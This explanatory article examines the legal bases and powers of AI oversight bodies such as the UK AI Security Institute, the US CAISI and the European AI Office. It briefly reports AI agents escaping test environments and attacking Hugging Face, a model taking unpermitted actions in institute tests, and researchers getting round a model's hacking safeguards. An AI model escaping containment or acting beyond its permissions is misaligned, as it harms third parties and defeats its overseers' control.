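# Enabling legislation and legal authority for AI oversight bodies

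## What is enabling legislation, and which AI oversight bodies have it?

An AI oversight body is a public or publicly recognised organisation that examines, supervises or audits AI developers or the systems they build. Governments have set up many since 2023, mostly to deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few can demand documents from a company and fine it. Others are evaluation institutes, government teams that test models and advise ministers but cannot compel anyone to act. This difference comes mostly from enabling legislation, which is a law that creates a body or gives it functions and powers.

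Enabling legislation is a term from administrative law. Ballotpedia's *Enabling statute*, which draws on Black's Law Dictionary, defines it as a law that permits something previously forbidden or that creates new powers. In the United States, it usually means an act of Congress that gives powers to an executive agency. Some of these laws also create the agency. American lawyers call such a law an organic statute, and it sets the original scope of the agency's authority, as Ballotpedia's *Organic statute* explains. One law may create an agency, and another passed decades later may give it authority over AI.

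A law creates a statutory body and gives it its powers, so a minister or president cannot abolish it alone. An executive decision creates a non-statutory body, which has no powers over outsiders beyond those its parent department already holds. An organisation chart does not reliably show which kind a body is. The Cabinet Office's *Classification Of Public Bodies*, the British government's guidance to its own departments, lists offices and taskforces that are groups of people inside a department. It also describes executive agencies, which have their own managers and accounts but remain legally part of the department, even where legislation set them up. A statutory office holder, by contrast, is a single post created by law.

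Suppose a town council worried about food poisoning pays three people to investigate restaurants. They can eat there, talk to customers and publish ratings, but they can see a kitchen only if the owner lets them in. Parliament then passes enabling legislation, an act that allows inspectors to enter any kitchen during opening hours and to close a dirty one. The same three people may do the inspecting, but an owner who refuses them entry now breaks the law.

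A law does not always apply from the day it passes. Commencement is the date on which a provision of an enacted law starts to apply. Erskine May's *Commencement*, part of the standard guide to procedure in the UK Parliament, explains that an act may start after a fixed period or when a minister makes regulations to start it, and that different provisions may start at different times. An act with no commencement clause takes effect on royal assent, the monarch's formal approval. UK Parliament's *Coming into force* adds that ministers may have discretion over when to bring a law into force.

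The restaurant act might let inspectors enter from June but close restaurants only from the following January. An inspector who finds rats in September can record them but do nothing about them. Her right to enter has legal effect, meaning it changes the owner's legal position, but her finding does not yet have any.

### Five things a body may have or lack

The claim that a country "has an AI regulator" can mean any of five things: the body has a legal basis (a law that provides for it), powers over people and companies that have not agreed to deal with it, a named head, staff, or money. In practice, bodies have some of these without the others more often than one might expect. A law can provide for an authority before anyone has chosen its head, a minister can announce a head who has no team, and a team can have salaries, computers and a full programme of work but no right to demand documents.

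Powers are a partial exception, because a body can compel a private company only if some law allows it to. That law need not be about AI or be the body's own. For example, a financial supervisor that writes to its banks about AI relies on authority it has held for years.

The British institute is the clearest case of an oversight body with staff and money but no legal powers. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) describes how the Frontier AI Taskforce became a permanent institute, now called the AI Security Institute, and kept its research team. The government had given the taskforce an initial £100 million and promised to maintain the 2024–25 level of funding each year to the end of the decade, provided the need continued. The institute relied on companies' pledges for access to models and on voluntary information sharing, and it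 took no responsibility for decisions to release a model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) records that it still has no statutory mandate.

The table compares this institute with three other bodies and Kenya's AI Commissioner, which is so far only proposed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a testing unit in the Department of Commerce. The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. A competent authority is a national body that an EU member state designates to apply the Act in that country. Post-holders and budgets change much faster than a body's legal basis, so the last three columns mostly give the source of each item. The British row describes the institute at its founding.

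| Body | Legal basis | Powers over outsiders | Named head | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None of its own; a government decision of 2023 | None; companies choose which models to submit | Chair in post, chief executive still to be found | Research team of the former taskforce | £100 million at first, then yearly funding |
| US CAISI | None of its own; a unit of the Department of Commerce | None of its own; developers take part by agreement | The department's choice | Department employees | Department budget |
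| European AI Office | EU AI Act | Can request information, evaluate models, and restrict or withdraw them; fines | The Commission's choice | Commission staff | Commission budget |
| EU national competent authority | EU AI Act, together with the state's own designation | Yes, once the state has designated it and given it the powers | Differs by state | The state must supply them | The state must supply it |
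| Kenya's AI Commissioner | A bill in committee | None unless the bill passes | No post to fill yet | None | None |

Only the EU bodies in the table have enabling legislation, and the national authority still depends on a further act by its own government. The British and American institutes can work without waiting for a legislature, but they cannot compel cooperation.

### How common each arrangement is

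Five bodies are too few to show what is typical. Schwab and colleagues chose a larger sample of nineteen states and territories plus the European Union. None of the twenty hosts a frontier developer, but each has some influence on how others buy, deploy and regulate the models. These criteria exclude the United States and China. The paper is a working draft, and its figures reflect the data as of 30 July 2026.

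For this document analysis, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators between 8 June and 30 July, using the same search terms for every jurisdiction. They looked for rules on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibitions and the means of detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They included a text if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised sub-class of it, or if it responded to risks specific to such models. 101 instruments met these criteria, ranging from statutes to national strategies. For each provision, the researchers recorded who must do what, and with what legal force. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. A language model proposed much of the coding, a researcher checked every field against the original text, and outside experts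 reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

These texts name 144 governance actors, ranging from ministries to standards bodies. Governments created only 31 of them specifically for AI. The rest are older institutions, of which 84 have since acquired a formal AI mandate and 29 do work that involves AI without one. The largest groups are ministries and departments (53) and sectoral regulators (33).

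Nearly half of the 144 bodies (48 percent) hold enforcement powers, but Schwab and colleagues found such powers in only four of the 31 bodies made for AI: the European AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and Kenya's commissioner, whose office exists only in a bill. Most of the authority to punish belongs to older institutions rather than to those with knowledge of AI models.

The paper codes nine of the 144 as dedicated AI regulators, but five of the nine have no enforcement powers: the British and Canadian institutes and their German, Indian and Australian counterparts. In the British case, at least, the lack of powers was deliberate. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in the founding document that the institute "is not a regulator", so it is odd to count it as a regulator that lacks powers.

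Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the European AI Office can compel developers to act on its findings. If its tests show that a model is dangerous, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. The British institute can publish its results and share them with the developer and the government, but it cannot require a change to the model.

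Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluating AI, six of them in binding law. Only two of those six require the company that built a model to evaluate it, one in the EU AI Act and one in South Korea's framework act on AI. Another 23 of the 136 set up institutes, testing programmes and the like without requiring anyone to run a test. Governments seem to have found it easier to hire evaluators than to make companies submit to evaluation, since hiring seldom needs a vote in parliament.

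The finding concerns only the evaluating bodies, so evaluation outside the EU may still lead to action. A ministry or sectoral regulator in the same country may well have powers over the same company, and an institute could pass its results along. But the mapping shows that no rule obliges the ministry or regulator to act on those results.

The paper uses a sample chosen for range and warns against generalising from it. Its categories come partly from the EU AI Act, which it concedes helps explain the EU's good showing. It also leaves out defence and national security, where some governments may have powers that they do not publish. Most important here, it codes a body's formal powers but does not measure its staff, budget or technical skill. Of the five things in the table, the mapping therefore covers only the legal basis and the powers, and a body could score perfectly on both without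 the staff to use those powers. The paper does cite one critic's judgement that the European AI Office has too few resources for its mandate.

Guidance that isn't legally binding can still put pressure on companies to comply. The sample contains no binding law from Japan, yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and suppliers who want government contracts have an obvious reason to comply. In the Emirates, the central bank's guidance on AI is formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. In both cases the pressure comes from an existing relationship, with the state as customer or the supervisor as licensor, and a new institute without such a relationship can't rely on the same pressure.

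Whether an oversight body needs its own law therefore depends on what it is supposed to do, and to whom. A team that tests models that companies share willingly needs one less than a team that must deal with companies that refuse.

A separate difficulty is when oversight bodies should get their powers. The restaurant inspector who could enter in June but not close anything until January was at least learning her job in the meantime. It is debatable whether regulators and auditors of frontier AI should likewise get legal authority before the rules they apply take effect, since early powers have drawbacks and there may be little to use them on.

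People often try to settle both matters by comparison. They argue that oversight bodies have failed in states whose public institutions lack the money, staff, independence or court support to carry out their own laws, and that governments dealing with frontier developers should learn from this. How far the comparison holds depends on why those bodies failed and whether the same causes exist in London, Brussels or Washington.

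## Which tasks require a power granted by law?

An oversight body needs no statute for work that everyone involved has agreed to, but it needs legal authority to compel a company that refuses. Contracts, government purchasing and older statutes are enough for some tasks between these two cases, and for more of them in the United States than one might expect.

### Where a body's powers come from

In the United States, a federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), a dispute about how to spread the cost of telephone equipment over its life. The Federal Communications Commission wanted the states to follow its method when they set local telephone rates, and the Court held that Congress had not given it the power to require this. A president can use an executive order to direct how agencies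 use their existing powers, but not to give them new ones.

The Court has since become stricter about what an agency may find in an old statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it rejected an Environmental Protection Agency plan to shift electricity generation away from coal, and held that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. An agency that claimed a 1950 statute let it license frontier AI would therefore have to convince a judge that this is the best reading, and quite possibly that Congress clearly intended it.

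British ministers can create an advisory or research body without an act of Parliament, because anyone may hire people, rent offices and sign contracts. Parliament votes each department's budget every year, but under *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's handbook for departments, spending on significant, continuing functions should normally have its own legislation as well. This rule governs how departments deal with Parliament, and it gives a developer little to argue in court. But a minister who tried to compel a developer without statutory power would probably lose quickly in court.

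An EU regulation such as the AI Act binds companies directly, without a national law, but fining them can require one. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid model in which the member states and the European Commission share enforcement. The Commission fines providers of general-purpose models, but for other AI systems each state must adopt its own penalties within the Act's upper limits, as the law firm Freshfields explains. If a state's parliament has not yet passed those penalties, the national authority may be unable to fine a company that it finds in clear breach of the regulation.

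### The tasks one by one

| Task | What a body can do without its own statute | What needs a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Publish research | All of it | Nothing |
| Test a model offered to it | All of it, by agreement | Nothing |
| Demand documents | Obtain them from contractors, or through another body's older powers | A general power to demand them |
| Demand access to an unreleased model | Obtain it from contractors that accepted such a term | Access to anyone else's model |
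| Protect trade secrets | Sign a confidentiality agreement | Exemption from freedom of information law; criminal penalties for leaks |
| Order a change | Ask for it, or write it into a contract | A binding order |
| Stop a release | Ask for a delay; in the US, perhaps use export controls | A general power to block releases |
| Fine | Nothing | All of it |
| Charge fees | Set a price for a service that the company wants | A compulsory levy |

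An oversight body needs no statutory power to publish research, because publication changes nobody's legal position. Nor does it need one to run tests if the developer consents. CAISI works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading frontier developers, on this basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Without consent, a team that probed a company's servers might be committing a crime.

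Voluntary agreement becomes less reliable when an oversight body demands documents. A government can make disclosure a condition of its contracts, and American courts generally allow a president to do this if the condition has a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. But a developer that doesn't need federal customers may decline. Access to an unreleased model is a larger demand, because the model is the company's most valuable property and a power to collect documents may not cover it. The EU AI Act deals with documents and access in separate articles.

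An oversight body needs legal protection against other people's demands for the trade secrets it holds. It can promise confidentiality in a contract, but a contract does not override freedom of information law, which a journalist or rival company may use to request the file. A new private auditor has only its contract, while American bodies can rely on general legislation. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to leak such information.

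A company may agree to change or postpone a model. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model more widely only after officials approved in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* suggests that the company had little choice, because the government had just used export law to force a rival to withdraw two models. An official without such a law can make the same request, but she cannot force a company to comply if it refuses.

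Fines always need a statute to define the offence, set a maximum and provide an appeal. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, for instance, included civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for large frontier developers. Compulsory fees need a statute too. In *Attorney-General v Wilts United Dairies* (1921), an English court struck down a charge of twopence a gallon that the wartime food controller had demanded for a licence to buy milk, because Parliament had not authorised it. *Loper Bright* arose because herring boats had to pay for observers the government required them to carry, under a law that did not say who should pay. An AI body that billed developers for tests they did not want could face the same objection.

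### Older American laws that might cover frontier AI

Because a new statute may take years, American lawyers have looked for usable powers in existing ones. The broadest survey is the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. It examines whether existing law could support a complete regime in which the government tracks and licenses advanced chips, the training of frontier models and their release. It concludes that existing law could not, but that several statutes could support parts of such a regime, and it ranks them by how useful and realistic they are.

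Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president steer industry for the "national defense", and has widened the meaning of that phrase several times. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden's executive order of 2023 appears to have relied on this section when it required developers to report on their training runs, on the security of their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and on the results of attempts to make the models misbehave. Until then, the Commerce Department had used section 705 mostly for one-off surveys of particular industries. A permanent duty to report was new, but according to the memorandum, the main public objections to it were legally weak. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

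Title I of the same act might provide broader authority. It lets the government allocate materials and facilities, so the government could in theory give scarce chips only to companies that met its safety conditions. But no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and the author considered this use unlikely.

Export controls require companies to obtain a licence before they send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that new rules normally require. It did this to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022, with immediate effect. The controls generally exempt software that anyone may download, and free speech protections limit them further. In the 1990s, courts struck down export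 rules against publishing encryption software. Model weights may have weaker free speech protection, since they instruct a computer and no human can read them.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency of foreign origin "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve foreign countries or nationals. Biden's order used it to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. But the act excludes "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights qualify. It also gives the president little power over domestic transactions, such as a Californian developer's sale to a Californian hospital.

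The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has two relevant powers. Under section 6(b) of its founding act, it can make companies hand over confidential business information for an industry study, even if nobody accuses them of anything. Under section 5, it can sue over deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. In data security cases, most defendants settled and accepted specific safeguards and outside audits. Some companies had to delete models built on illegally collected data. The commission could try the same approach with careless AI developers, one case at a time, although the memorandum cites commentators who call section 5 an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development.

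### Can a president order vetting before release?

In May 2026, when the White House was considering a review system for new models, Ball and Frazier (2026) concluded in *Kicking the Tires* that the president had no clear authority to impose one. They quickly dismissed the emergency powers act and the Communications Act of 1934. After a longer discussion of the Defense Production Act, they decided that its information powers, which Congress meant for checking supply chains and industrial readiness, did not fit the compulsory handover of a model. The 2024 memorandum defended a different requirement, a duty to send the government reports about a model, and a court could uphold that duty while rejecting compulsory handover of the model itself.

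Under one voluntary proposal, developers would give CAISI two or three weeks to test a new model. If the tests showed a serious danger of hacking, the federal cybersecurity agency could use an existing recovery fund to help hospitals, utilities and local governments prepare. Officials would have to protect the information developers shared, because developers would otherwise stop sharing it.

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June was voluntary too. It rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the law firm Fenwick found no penalty for a developer that declines to take part and no authority to delay or block a release.

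Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls, which were not on Ball and Frazier's shortlist. He sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. A US company had told officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards against using the models for hacking. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

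Whether the letter was lawful depends largely on what counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two grounds as a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither obviously covers a Canadian accountant who types a question into Fable. Under the bureau's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website when the letter went out. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under the controls, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered remote access.

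Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, nevertheless thought the authority plausible. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But this would justify controlling only particular answers, and a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if the company's filters cannot stop them. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical, because a user never receives the model's weights or code. The government could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk (distillation). Yet the regulations do not treat the release of compiled software to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees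 in Canada has sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, but his second letter did not address Fable.

### For and against stretching old law

The best reason to stretch an existing statute to cover AI is speed. The Commerce Department acted within an evening, whereas House Speaker Mike Johnson was still insisting in September that AI legislation could not be rushed, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. If a model really can help strangers break into power stations, a government that waits for a law written specifically for AI will act too late. Older statutes also come with agencies, forms and trained staff. Even the Center for American Progress, which harshly criticized the June letter,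 accepts that another administration might legitimately have done something similar.

One objection to using export controls is that they don't suit the problem. The rules distinguish people by nationality, so a ban prompted by worry about hackers applied to every foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that controls covering such employees may shut out some of the researchers who could fix the fault. The R Street Institute adds that export controls depend on physical checkpoints and serial numbers, which software lacks.

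The stronger objection is that developers have no standard to follow, because the export statute doesn't specify how safe a model must be and the letters are confidential. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, one-off private orders leave industry and the public unable to tell what threat the government is addressing. The Cato Institute (2026) warns of retaliation, a particular danger with a product that people use to express themselves. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a "supply chain risk", so suspicion of retaliation was inevitable whatever the officials' motives.

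These objections are weaker against demands for information than against orders to withdraw a product. If the government misreads section 705, a developer has filled in forms that the law did not require and perhaps exposed some secrets, whereas a misreading of the export rules can take a tool away from millions of people overnight. There is a decent argument for using old law to gather information now, and for using it to stop a model only in an emergency, briefly and with a court able to review the order. Routine approval of new models is the sort of large power that the Supreme Court now expects Congress to grant in clear words.

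### What happens when a developer refuses?

Suppose an oversight body asks for the results of safety tests on a model that a developer plans to release in two months, and the developer refuses.

In the European Union, the first obstacle is that the AI Act may cover only models already on the market, as some lawyers argue. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The official said they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So while a model stays in the laboratory, its developer can probably refuse the AI Office without penalty, and the office must wait for a release or an accident.

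Once the model is on the market, the AI Office may start with an informal dialogue, and the Commission may then send a formal request. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request can cover the documentation that the Act requires and anything else necessary to check compliance. It must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and mention the possible fines. The provider "shall supply" the information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the office headed its first requests, in August 2026, "Simple request for information". This left some room for confusion, because elsewhere in the Act a company may ignore a simple request. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says this is so for certain AI systems, but warns that model providers who ignore a request risk a fine.

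If the developer still withholds information, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the Office to first consult the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Office may then evaluate the model if the information it has gathered is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. The new test results replace the missing ones and may be better evidence.

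If the evaluation has a bad result, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows corrective measures that range from reducing the risk to withdrawing the model. The Commission may request measures to reduce the risk only if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Although these are called requests, Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* confirms that refusing either the access or the measure is a ground for a fine.

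An intentional or negligent breach can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion risks up to €600 million. For one with €100 million, the limit is €15 million, because 3 percent would be only €3 million. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider before imposing a fine, and the Court of Justice can review the amount in full. A developer willing to pay the fine could therefore withhold its test results for a good while.

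The Commission has so far used the early steps. In November 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Both companies had answered its first requests, but according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists that officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. A legal duty to answer is of limited use when a company does not know the answer, and Virkkunen said the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

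Under US federal law, CAISI can ask the developer again, but after that it must turn to other agencies. The Commerce Department could try to subpoena the results under section 705, but it would have to defend the subpoena in court. The Federal Trade Commission could demand the results for an industry study, although it has shown little interest in this kind of risk. If the developer sells to the government, a contract may already entitle officials to the results. An export letter might frighten the developer into cooperating, but it would restrict the model's use without requiring anyone to produce a document.

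Bills in Congress would make the answer simpler. The American AI Security Act, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model and its safety tests before release. The agency would have 30 days to review them, extendable by another 30, and the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-author was rewriting it at the end of November and might proceed without her Republican partner.

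A body with no statute, such as the British institute, has the fewest options. It can offer the developer better terms, tell ministers about the refusal, or make the refusal public if no confidentiality agreement forbids it. Ministers might turn to a regulator that already has powers over the company, such as the data protection authority, but that regulator may use its powers only for the purposes Parliament intended, which seldom include testing a model's hacking ability. If the developer still refuses, ministers can accept the refusal or ask Parliament for a law.

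## What can an AI institute without statutory powers achieve?

The UK AI Security Institute is the best test of how much an oversight body can do without statutory powers. It has operated for three years, continued through a change of governing party, and often tests models before their public release.

### How the British institute works

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology founded the institute in 2023 and gave it three tasks: testing advanced models, researching how to make them safer, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. A government team has some advantages over a private one in this work. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires secret knowledge that only governments have. Developers can also tell a government institute things they could not tell a rival, because competition law and trade secrets limit what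 companies share with each other.

The department ruled out certifying any model as safe. This was sensible, because a certificate would have made the institute look responsible for releases it had no power to stop.

The UK's AI Security Institute has over a hundred technical staff, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech Narayan (2026) gave as AI minister. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, which would put the British budget at about $80 million. The institute says it also has more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. The latest Budget set aside another £500 million, but that sum also has to pay for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

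The institute can use a released model much as any customer can. The AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, wrote after its first year that it regularly tested public models to keep track of what AI could do. It has to ask the developer for access to an unreleased model. It evaluated 16 models in that first year, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that took part. Narayan later described the early access as "really, really unique" and said that Britain shared it only with the United States, according to IT Pro's *Reports*.

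If the developer agrees, the British institute can get access to a model weeks before its release, when the EU's AI Office may still have no power to demand access.

Developers have their own reasons to agree to government testing. Ritchie, a Labour supporter who has also written on AI regulation for a book, points out in the essay *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that companies get a useful service for free. Government testers may find a fault that the company's own staff missed, and the company can tell customers and ministers that its model has been tested.

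### What the institute found, and what it could do about it

In 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking. According to Ritchie, the model found thousands of unknown security flaws, and the Chancellor told British banks to prepare for a major security event. In August the institute reported 19 cases of a model acting without permission, across 10 of 122 test runs.

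Producing a figure like this requires skilled people to build a setting in which a model could misbehave, run the test many times, and then work out which actions the model had permission to take. A regulator with full legal powers but without such staff could demand a company's test results, but it would struggle to check them.

After both findings, the institute could not order a fix, delay a release or decide who should have the model first. Anthropic decided who got Mythos first through Project Glasswing, which gave selected businesses early access so that they could repair their defences. A British hospital left off the list could not appeal to anyone. Ritchie notes that the company discussed the plan with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Apple, while the British government had no formal influence over it, even though a government institute had examined the model's dangerous abilities.

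The August result had the same limits. Nobody was required to repeat the test on other models, publish a comparable figure, or show that a later version behaved better. Ritchie compares the institute to the world's best fire alarm and asks for sprinklers and fire exits as well.

An AI institute without statutory powers can still usefully warn of risks if the right people listen. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the risk that AI systems might soon build better versions of themselves with little human involvement. They warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and may not be adequate for much more capable systems, though they said they remained highly uncertain (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham repeated their conclusion to a committee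 of MPs the next day, and the institute published the letter at his request (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that Burnham, alongside the letter, announced he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on keeping humans in control. He had already telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The letter was not the only reason for these steps, since Burnham had made AI a priority at the United Nations in September, and a cyberattack that probably used AI had just shut down services at the Department for Work and Pensions. But few regulators with full legal powers could get a prime minister to present their assessment to Parliament within a day.

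Even then, Burnham only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. His own experts had convinced him, but as prime minister he had no more power over developers than they did.

### What happened when the White House objected

The institute lost some of its access in September 2026, through no fault of its own. Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model to a set of American organisations but not to the institute. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Two days later, Politico revealed that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them.

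The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a senior official who said the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report. Anthropic appeared to have complied, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the company's model. It is less clear what OpenAI did, because it declined to comment.

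The White House had only made a request, but Anthropic had good reason to treat it as more than that, because the June export control letter had already made the danger of refusing clear.

By 11 October the White House had restored UK access to new AI models. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing the Telegraph, attributes this to lobbying by Narayan. The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

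The interruption therefore lasted weeks, and the institute could meanwhile test anything on public sale. But those were weeks before release, when testing is more valuable because the developer can still repair a flaw before it reaches customers and anyone exploits it. Britain also regained its access through a favour from another government, which may not help next time.

### An American institute with three names

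The American institute began much as the British one did. After President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the safety institute test their models before and after release.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute, which had been founded to promote safety, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept the voluntary testing but narrowed it to national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. He also gave the centre new tasks, including assessing foreign rivals' models and resisting what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies, among them the companies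 it tested.

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications and other non-statutory documents. By November the Associated Press was calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in about three years. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains that the order does not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants. A president can rename an office quickly, but only Congress can change the wording of a statute.

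Ministers in Britain did something similar, although less drastic, without a vote in Parliament. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee to explain that the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute. He had announced the change at a conference in Munich ten days earlier. The institute's founding document had listed harms to society, including bias and effects on democracy, as one of four priorities for testing. In his letter, Kyle emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

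Both institutes kept testing models. The two developers that signed agreements with the American institute in 2024 still work with it, under an executive order of June 2026 that leaves testing voluntary. An executive decision can evidently keep an oversight body going for years and through a change of government, but a minister can change the body's purpose at any time.

This flexibility helps research. A law passed in 2023 might have required the British institute to work on that year's concerns, when biased chatbot answers would have seemed more urgent than agents breaking out of their test environments. Without such a law, the institute could change its research as the technology changed. The same flexibility is a defect for developers who have to plan several years of safety work and for foreign governments that rely on the institute's results.

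A statute would fix only part of this. A minister would need Parliament's consent to remove a function written into law, but he could still appoint a head who had no interest in it, or give it no money. CAISI's $10 million illustrates how much a government can decide through the budget alone.

### Promises and a task force in place of a law

In September 2026, developers offered a substitute for official powers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could learn much more than a government team that receives a finished model shortly before its launch. They might see early versions, talk to the engineers, and notice that a worrying result had been left out of the final report.

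But a company that admits an evaluator can also send her away. A pledge doesn't stop a developer from narrowing her access in a difficult month, when access would matter most, and a private evaluator has little legal standing of her own. A pledge also leaves other companies free to do nothing. Amodei seems to accept these limits. In November he published a second essay with principles for legislation, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists risk assessments, auditing and independent evaluators among them.

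On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to watch over them. The accord covers more companies than the two September pledges, and breaking it would be somewhat embarrassing because the signatories made their promise next to the president. But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it as it stands.

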